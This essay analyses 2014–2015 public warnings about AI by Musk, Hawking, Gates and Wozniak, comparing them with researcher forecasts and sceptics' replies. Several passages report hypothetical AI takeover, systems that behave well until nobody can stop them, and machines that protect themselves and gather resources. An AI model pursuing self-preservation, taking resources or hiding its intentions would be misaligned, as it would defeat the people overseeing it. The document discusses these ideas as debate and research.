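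Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed Musk and Gates about AI on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum in southern China. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very hard. He wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reported that Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and recommended Bostrom's book. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), a China Daily report, adds that Gates praised Musk for investing in AI. Neither man gives a date in the excerpts that CSER published or in Emerj's account of the session, though Musk's five-year timeframe had been in the news only four months earlier.

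Gates argued that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on a very slow computer with little memory, which can exchange data with other brains only by talking. Once someone copied the algorithm onto silicon, he said, the result would be superhuman almost immediately, according to Emerj. If such an algorithm exists and someone can copy it, there would be hardly any gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, whenever the first arrived, so people could not count on a long period of human-level AI in which to prepare. This is compatible with the sequence he gave on Reddit, since finding the algorithm could take the few decades he mentioned there. He was exasperated by those who saw no problem. "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" he asked, in a remark that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) also reported.

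Gates later told the Wall Street Journal that people should not feel that Musk's control problem was imminent, and added "This is a case where Elon and I disagree", according to Inverse. He still thought that the problem could eventually emerge. In January 2015 he told Levy that he was certainly not among those who wanted to stop or slow AI. But in August 2026, Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported a memo in which he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan for a global slowdown, though he did not expect one.

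### Wozniak's certainty

Wozniak added his own warning in an interview with the Australian Financial Review on 23 March 2015. "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," he said, a stronger claim than Hawking or Gates had made. He also called the future "scary and very bad for people". Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* reprinted a longer quotation, in which he said that devices built to take care of everything for people would eventually think faster than them and get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently. He wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, but said he didn't know.

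"Eventually" is the only indication of time in that quotation, but what changed Wozniak's mind suggests a vague timescale. Entis (2015), in *Steve Wozniak*, reported that recent advances had persuaded him to take Kurzweil's predictions seriously. Tegmark (2015), in *Wozniak concerned about AI*, wrote that Wozniak had long dismissed the idea that machines might outstrip people within decades, and was now starting to consider it. Tegmark's summary therefore suggests that Wozniak had come to think this was possible, but it doesn't show that he predicted it.

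Wozniak's "no question" was also less firm than it sounds, since Quartz reported his view that simple physics could prevent robots from dominating the world. By March 2026, he had told an interviewer that AI often disappointed him and that he hardly used it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he's 'disappointed a lot' by AI*).

### The weapons letter of July 2015

Hawking, Musk and Wozniak all signed one statement with a short timescale, but it concerned a different danger, autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a research organisation that Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, released the open letter in late July 2015, to coincide with a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that can search for and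 kill people who meet certain criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets.

In a 2015 open letter, Hawking, Musk and other signatories wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, in practice if not in law, "within years, not decades". These weapons don't require AGI, because a quadcopter that recognises a person and fires uses narrow AI, as does software that tells dog breeds apart. The forecast therefore required much less progress beyond the technology of 2015 than the warnings about superintelligence did.

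The signatories also predicted only that armies would be able to use the weapons within years, not that they would use them. Fortune (2015) blurred this distinction by reporting that the weapons "could be in use" within years. Gizmodo described the capability as "only a few years or decades away", which removed the signatories' contrast between years and decades.

Most people would take "years, not decades" to mean less than ten years, which sets a limit of July 2025. A very literal reader could argue that "decades" begins at 20 years, which would move the limit to July 2035.

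The rest of the letter contains conditional predictions without dates. If any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear bombs, the weapons need no rare or expensive raw materials, so they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. They would eventually reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. To prevent this, the signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

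This letter had far more support from AI researchers than Musk's comment did. The copy that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) published gives a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The total on the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) later reached 34,378. Hassabis signed, although he found Musk's views on superintelligence extreme. Two former presidents of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, also signed. These signatures are good evidence that people who knew the field thought such weapons were close, but not that they expected dangerous general AI in the same period.

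### The time limits compared

Hawking gave only a latest date, so his prediction could come true in any year but can't fail before 2115. Gates's sequence can fail in both directions, since he would have expected serious concern too late if it arose well before 2035. The table converts each statement into calendar dates where possible and shows which can be checked by December 2026. For danger from more general systems, Musk allowed ten years at most, the earliest date that Gates's words reasonably support is 20 years away, and Hawking's limit is 100 years. The short limits from Gates and the weapons letter are for narrow AI.

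| Speaker | Date | Event predicted | Time limit, given or implied | Can anyone check it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | November 2014 | A risk of something seriously dangerous happening | November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest | Yes, but the result depends on the reading |
| Hawking | December 2014 | Full AI could end the human race | None | No |
| Gates | 21 January 2015 | Job losses become a dramatic problem | Not by 2025, but possibly by 2035 to 2045 | Only the first part |
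| Gates | 28 January 2015 | Very good vision, speech understanding and translation | January 2025 | Yes |
| Gates | 28 January 2015 | Robots can pick fruit and move hospital patients | January 2025, or 2045 on a generous reading | Yes, on the ten-year reading |
| Gates | 28 January 2015 | AI is intelligent enough to be a concern | About 2035 to 2065, on the assumptions above | Only if it comes early |
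| Gates | March 2015 | AI is superhuman almost as soon as it has a human-like learning algorithm | None | No |
| Wozniak | March 2015 | Computers take over from humans | None, though he had begun to consider "within decades" | No |
| Hawking | May 2015 | Computers are likely to overtake humans in intelligence | May 2115 | Only if it comes early |
| Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and thousands of others | July 2015 | Autonomous weapons are feasible | July 2025, or July 2035 on the most literal reading | Yes, on the ten-year reading |
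| Hawking | October 2015 | Human-level AI eventually arrives | None, and he distrusted anyone who was sure | No |

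## What were the dates based on, and how did they compare with researchers' forecasts?

Musk's one stated reason for his deadline was that only people with direct exposure to companies like DeepMind could know how fast AI was improving. If this was a good reason, DeepMind's leaders should have expected similar dates. One of them had been publishing his forecasts since before the company was founded.

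### What a founder of DeepMind expected

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, and was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036. Legg's reasoning started from his expectation that computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second would be commonplace by 2020.

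At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had mostly learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in. That forecast ran to the end of 2019, within weeks of Musk's five-year mark. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, fits most of that description but did not appear until 2022.

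In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. A log-normal curve through those three points gives about a 15% chance by November 2019 and 36% by November 2024. So Legg considered human-level AI within Musk's ten years a serious possibility, but less likely than not.

Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Multiplying those figures by 36% gives a chance of between 2% and 18%, which is on the high side because it assumes that the AI is badly made. Musk could reasonably call a chance of that size a "risk", but it is much too low to support "10 years at most".

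One of Legg's answers may explain where five years came from. Asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it learned in one game to others. By the end of 2013 DeepMind's Atari program had learned seven games from the pixels, though it learned each one from scratch. Someone who had heard this view at DeepMind and then seen the program might well have dated the five years from then. This is only a guess, since nothing shows that Musk ever discussed the milestone with Legg.

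Legg's forecast was public, so an outsider could have known it without any direct exposure to DeepMind. It has hardly changed since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he sees a 50% chance that by 2028 an agent will be able to handle the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects AI with the full range of human thought, including the ability to develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

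### What the OpenAI emails show

In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that they hoped would compete with Google and DeepMind. Musk later fell out with the others and sued. A jury sided with Altman in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The dispute made many of the founders' private emails public.

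The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begin on 25 May 2015, six months after Musk's comment on Edge, so they can't show what he was thinking when he wrote it. In the first, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman proposed building "the first general AI", and Musk agreed.

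Neither man gave a year for AGI in the 2015 emails, which were mostly about money, recruitment and publicity. In November, Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He was clearly in a hurry, but that doesn't show how soon he expected AGI, since someone who thinks a rival is ahead will hurry whether AGI is five years away or thirty.

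In an email of 19 February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% in two to three years, but maybe not 50%. He didn't define a deep mind, and the published copy has a redacted passage just before this, so he may have given a reason that isn't public. If he meant something like AGI, he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of it by early 2019. This supports the risk reading of his comment on Edge, since it suggests he could talk urgently about an outcome he thought less likely than not. He also wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he may have set the odds high on purpose.

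Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, disagreed in a reply the same morning. He said that researchers still had to solve several problems to reach human-level AI, including learning without labelled examples and transferring knowledge between tasks, and that AI was still doing "pretty badly with language". He wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas."

By July 2017 Sutskever was much more optimistic. He told Musk that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. That adds up to 2023 to 2025, and Musk's outer limit was 2024. So people with inside knowledge did sometimes arrive at dates as early as Musk's, but Sutskever made this forecast nearly three years after Musk's comment on Edge. Sutskever's nearer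 predictions were also too early. He thought that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AI should consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020.

Musk's dates have changed much more than Legg's. In May 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would arrive by 2029, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. At the trial in April 2026 he testified that he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

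### Hawking's argument from Moore's law

Hawking did not claim any inside knowledge. He gave an argument, and the extract from his London talk that Tech Monitor published has most of its steps:

1. Evolution implies that there is no difference in kind between an earthworm's brain and a human one.
2. Computers can therefore, in principle, match human intelligence or improve on it.
3. Computers double their speed and memory every two years, which Hawking called Moore's law.
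4. Genetic engineering may make people more intelligent too, but more slowly.
5. So computers are likely to overtake people within 100 years.

Worms and people both have biological brains, so the second step follows from the first only if a computer can do whatever a nervous system does. Most AI researchers would accept that premise, and Hawking had argued for it in his 2014 article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek.

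The move from the third step to the conclusion is harder to defend. Doubling every two years multiplies computing power by 32 in ten years and by about a million billion in a hundred. At that rate, matching a person would take 20 years if it required a thousand times the computing power of 2015, 40 years if it required a million times as much, and 60 years if it required a billion times as much. A forecaster can therefore be very wrong about how much computing a brain does and still be right about the century, provided the doubling continues and computing power is the only thing missing.

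AI in 2015 lacked more than computing power. A chess program on a computer a million times faster would play better chess, but it still couldn't hold a conversation. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala described a class of forecasts as "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished between grind, which is progress that comes from steady work and money, and insight, which requires a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, because nobody could predict when it would be proved. A forecast based on computing power is therefore sound only if the forecaster has first shown that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing.

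Some of the people most worried about AI agreed with this criticism. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In December 2014 he wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would come, because it also depended on breakthroughs in algorithms. A month earlier, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* had responded to the physicist Lee Smolin, who thought the case for worrying was just a prediction from Moore's law. It said that neither MIRI nor Bostrom's institute argued that way, and that they did not think AI progress was "exponential" in general. Musk had used almost the same word in his comment on Edge, although he had been recommending Bostrom's book for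 months.

Sutskever's email of July 2017 contains the best defence of Hawking's argument. He wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along, but researchers had needed modern hardware to make them work. He argued that faster machines allow bigger experiments, which lead researchers to the right algorithms, just as a large enough particle accelerator would lead physicists to the right theory. He also thought Moore's law underestimated how quickly hardware for deep learning would improve. He expected it to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Over four years, that is a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of four under Hawking's rule.

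Even with this defence, the argument supports a long deadline much better than a short one. A century leaves plenty of time for several unplanned discoveries. Over Musk's ten years, Hawking's version of Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement, and nothing in the argument suggests this would be enough.

### What the most-cited researchers expected

The best evidence of what researchers thought before the warnings is a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50%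 and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist, or ticked "never". The table gives the median years.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
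| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. People who attend such meetings tend to think that AGI is worth working on now. The most-cited authors are a better guide to opinion in the field as a whole, although only 29 of them replied.

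People who think the question is silly may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and pressed them by email. Only three answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's medians, so there was no sign that those who hadn't replied expected later dates, but two people are too few to be sure. Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of the medians. Only 1.2% of all respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance, but 16.5% did for a 90% chance, so the 90% medians of 2070 and 2075 are somewhat too early.

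#### What a 10% chance by 2024 means for Musk

The most-cited authors' median year for a 10% chance of human-level AI happened to be the same year as Musk's outer limit. That gives him some support, because leading researchers didn't regard human-level AI within about a decade as absurd, and most people would call a one-in-ten chance of something that might go badly wrong a risk. Musk could also point out that the last questionnaires went out in May 2013, months before DeepMind published its Atari results.

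But a researcher who gives a 10% chance by 2024 thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen by then. The 10% was also the chance that the machine would exist, not that it would do harm. In answer to a separate question, the 29 authors gave an average 21% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be bad, including 8% for an existential catastrophe. Multiplying 10% by 21% gives about 2%, which is generous because it assumes the harm would come at once. The estimate is rough, because it combines a median with an average, and the people who expected AI soonest may have been more worried. It also leaves out dangers from weaker systems, which Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about. Still, 2% is only a fifth of the 10% chance of disaster that readers might naturally infer from Musk's word "risk".

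Bostrom thought these dates were too early, writing in *Superintelligence* that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". MIRI made the same point in November 2014, and explained that it wanted research to begin at once because the safety problem might take several decades to solve. So Musk can't have taken his deadline from Bostrom, although he took much of his reasoning about danger from him.

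### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom's figures gave the wrong impression of the field. In March 2016 he had AAAI ask 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records in AI, one question. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

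Musk had written about "digital superintelligences", so this survey is close to a direct test of whether senior researchers shared his timing. None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, more than a year after Musk's outer limit. However, Etzioni asked for their best guess, not for probabilities. A fellow who saw a 10% chance within ten years would still have ticked "more than 25 years", so the 0% result doesn't show how many thought superintelligence was possible in that time.

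Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked the experts whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about this, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and was annoyed to see his answer treated as evidence that he was not worried.

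They also argued that the two sets of answers agree, and the figures are consistent with that. The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their median year for human-level AI and only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. This implies an even chance of superintelligence by roughly 2080, so most of Etzioni's respondents should have chosen a date after 2041. Etzioni replied in November 2016 that he and they still disagreed on many details, and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

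Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The headline date for human-level AI was 2062, but Slate Star Codex pointed out that several respondents were practically certain it would arrive by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

### The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years

Researchers can agree on a forecast and still be wrong, and AI has a long history of failed forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 published predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Forecasters' dates commonly differed by fifty years, but about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. One possible explanation, which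 Armstrong and Sotala mention without endorsing, is that 20 years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for the forecast to be proved wrong during that researcher's career.

They also reported that experts and non-experts had made nearly identical predictions, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 others (39%) falling in the 16-to-25-year range. This finding became popular, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. To identify experts, Armstrong had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached a date, where "expert authority" meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition with no further argument. As a result, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups.

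Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. Their forecasts still disagreed widely, and many had failed. Psychologists have also found that experts do best when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts when AGI will arrive gets almost none. These are good reasons to distrust any single date, but they don't show that experts are no better than anyone else. The original comparison couldn't have shown that either, because most of the predictions had not yet come due. It could only show that experts and non-experts gave similar answers.

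When Armstrong also sorted the forecasters by field, predictions of AI in about 20 years were most common among AGI researchers and futurists. Of the predictions from AGI researchers, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of those from futurists and 27% of those from other AI researchers.

AI Impacts (2015), a research group Grace helped start, had already reanalyzed the same data using different rules. It recorded the first year in which each person claimed human-level AI would be more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. Surveys also tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them, while surveys also reach people who would otherwise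 have kept quiet.

Musk appealed to inside knowledge, which included what DeepMind's founders chose to tell him as an investor. They wanted to build AGI, so they belonged to the group that forecast the earliest dates. He may have learned real facts about their progress, but they were an unusually optimistic sample of the field.

Musk's own limit was earlier still. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, "five to ten years" becomes 2021, seven years after the comment and well short of the usual 16 to 25 years. The comparison is imperfect, because Musk was writing about danger and the forecasters in the study were writing about human-level AI. But a ten-year limit was short enough that his prediction could be proved wrong while people still remembered it.

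Gates's timing was much more conventional. The estimate of 2035 to 2065 for his concern about superintelligence begins 20 years after he spoke, which is within the usual range, but most of it falls after that range. Its midpoint is 2050, the year the most-cited authors gave for an even chance of human-level AI. Hawking's "within the next 100 years" would become 2065 under Armstrong's rule and 2115 under AI Impacts' method. AI Impacts warned that this method could make people seem to expect AI much later than they did.

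## How did AI researchers answer the warnings?

Most of the AI researchers who responded publicly didn't address Musk's timeframe of five to ten years. His comment had been on Edge only briefly, and they were responding to the more general idea that AI might one day turn on people, which they associated with Musk, Hawking and Hollywood. Several thought this was centuries away or that the idea was confused. Others thought the danger was worth studying but not close. DeepMind's founders were in the second group, which is awkward for Musk because he had cited his exposure to DeepMind as the reason to believe him.

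### Far too early to worry

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and by 2014 was running Rethink Robotics. Robohub published his answer, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, on 11 November 2014, three days before Musk's email to Brockman. Brooks told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

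Brooks thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning lets a program sort pictures into cats and other things, but the program still doesn't know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It can't explain its answer, work out what follows from it, or consider what would be true if the answer were wrong, and it has no goals. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need all of this, plus a good grasp of human motives.

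Rodney Brooks used his own robots as examples. He wrote that the Roomba perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in the world, because it starts on a schedule, copes with moved furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the dirt stops rattling in its suction system. But it treats a person as just another obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, backs off when it bumps into someone, but it can't connect that person with the one who trained it. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give such robots broad knowledge of the world. He added that researchers had known for decades how hard it is to connect a computer's symbols to the things they stand for, and had made little progress.

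Brooks did not expect faster computers to produce a dangerous AI. He pointed out that people had been building winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird. Computing power helped, but the engineers mainly needed to understand the mathematics of stalling. Brooks thought a dangerous AI would have to understand the world directly, outwit people and handle objects better than they do. He considered each of these much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, and he expected the work to take centuries.

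A few lines later he called the timescale "a completely open question", citing Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions, which he took to show that everyone was guessing. He also repeated the study's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts. He then again told readers to relax, because AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years, with spectacular luck.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes a comment by Kaj Sotala, who found it curious that Brooks could say nobody knew and then sound so sure that human-level AI was too distant to matter. Sotala concluded that it might come soon or might take a very long time, and that people shouldn't be confident in either direction. MIRI added that someone in 1850 who knew the long record of failed flying machines could reasonably doubt that one would fly within 60 years, but had no grounds for saying it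 would take centuries. MIRI accepted that this comparison also works against anyone who thinks AGI is near, since people in 2015 might have been like someone in 1750 waiting for the Wright brothers.

Brooks had a better case than this exchange suggests. A long list of missing abilities is good evidence against "10 years at most", but it doesn't support "a few hundred years" over 50. For that, Brooks would have had to know how long each missing ability would take, and that no single discovery would supply several at once.

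Stuart Russell answered Brooks's timescale of centuries with a story from physics in a reply for Edge. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell retold the story in 2016 and added that detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed a few years later.

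Russell chose a very favourable case for his argument, since few expert denials fail overnight. Szilard also had only an idea in 1933, and did not demonstrate the uranium reaction it needed until March 1939. The story is still a fair warning about relying on an expert's "never", because a government that had based its plans on Rutherford's word would have been badly wrong within 12 years.

#### Overpopulation on Mars

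Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, made the most quoted sceptical remark. He first said in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported a shorter version from a conference the following March: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

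Ng argued in part that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he said he didn't know which. His best evidence came from translation. Software like Baidu's had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text that existed, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated much worse than a person who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was his whole answer when the interviewer asked whether there might be sentient AI in 40 years.

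He also said the problem was so distant that he didn't know how to work on it productively. In San Francisco he said he didn't mind other people forming committees to study it, as long as he didn't have to join one. MIRI disagreed that there was nothing to do yet, and pointed to its guide to technical problems that researchers could already work on. The comparison with Mars is also weak because overpopulation builds up slowly and in plain view, so colonists could deal with it when it came. Bostrom worried about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and people who wait to see that problem would see it too late.

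In a December 2014 essay, Oren Etzioni, who later polled the AAAI fellows, made the much bolder claim that the emergence of full AI within 25 years was "far less likely than an asteroid striking the earth and annihilating us". The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduces the essay at length. Asteroids the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any 25 years is about 1 in 4 million.

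Etzioni's evidence was far too weak to support odds like that. According to the extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that no program could read an elementary school textbook or pass a science test for fourth-graders (about ten years old). That is a reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but the most-cited researchers had already put the chance of it by 2024 at 10%, and in Etzioni's own poll six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years. He probably meant the asteroid as a figure of speech.

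### Machines with no will of their own

Etzioni's main objection was that people who feared AI confused intelligence with autonomy, and assumed that a clever enough computer would develop a will and goals of its own. AI is a tool like a calculator, he argued, and a calculator does not start doing sums for its own purposes. Some programs, such as computer viruses, do act by themselves, but they aren't intelligent. Watson, the IBM program that won Jeopardy!, was intelligent in a narrow way but had "zero autonomy" and no desire to play again.

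The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was one of two critics from outside AI research who made related arguments. In a reply to Lanier that MIRI quotes, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped one species of primate that way, and that an engineered mind need not share the urge. He found it telling that the people predicting doom never imagined AI developing "along female lines", with plenty of ability and no desire to rule.

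The philosopher John Searle went further in his review of Bostrom's book. He argued that a malicious machine is dangerous only if its malice is real, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers have none. He even denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess, since it wasn't conscious of anything. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but not that machines would set out to do so from desires of their own.

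Russell replied that none of this addressed the real concern, which was the ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A good decision means one that scores well on whatever objective the designers gave the machine. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Like Bostrom, Russell expected a capable enough system to protect itself and gather resources.

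He put the first problem in mathematical terms, in a passage that MIRI reprints. If a system controls *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values to get the best score. If people care about one of those quantities, the result may be terrible.

For example, a machine might divide 100 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a town, which gets *y*, so *x* + *y* = 100. Its objective is the factory's output, which rises with *x*. Its score is highest when *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, so the town gets no water, simply because the objective doesn't include it. If the factory and the town had separate supplies, changing *y* would not affect the score, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". Adding the town to the objective would solve this case, but the general problem is harder because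 designers would have to list everything people care about and give each item the right weight.

MIRI made the same point to Searle with a thought experiment. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steered a robot knight that could crush you, you would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue's moves tend to produce and how good it is at producing them. You would care little about whether it really "plays chess". MIRI also cited a real case from 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes by efficiently doing something its programmers had not intended.

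MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, which is the first half of Bostrom's argument. It said he had missed the second half, that planners with very different goals have similar reasons to take resources and remove threats. An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being better at getting food and space.

These replies answer Searle and Pinker fairly well, but they don't fully answer Etzioni. Knight Capital's software could lose money that fast because the firm had connected it to the market and let it trade without human approval. A program that answers one question and stops has no opportunity to gather anything. So the danger depends partly on whether people give capable systems the freedom to act. MIRI expected economic incentives to push people to grant that freedom, and Etzioni doesn't explain in his essay why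 they wouldn't.

#### Dietterich's four steps

Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, worked out where that freedom would matter. Many of the warnings relied on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that this would not happen by accident, because it needs a particular kind of system that can repeat four steps:

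1. It carries out experiments on the world, since outside mathematics and parts of physics reasoning alone rarely produces new knowledge.
2. It uses the experiments to discover simplifying patterns that make hard computations manageable.
3. It designs new hardware and algorithms that exploit those patterns.
4. It gives the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same.

He thought that the first and third steps were clearly feasible, and that some programs already did versions of them.

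The second step is an obstacle because most interesting problems, from game strategy to the structure of molecules, belong to a class called NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve such a problem exactly grows exponentially with its size. If each extra element doubles the time, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more elements, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that only built faster copies of itself would gain very little, so it would have to keep finding new shortcuts.

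Eric Horvitz, who headed Microsoft Research's main laboratory and had himself been president of AAAI, made this argument with Dietterich in an October 2015 article, *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of these limits, but allowed that self-design might lead to significant jumps in ability.

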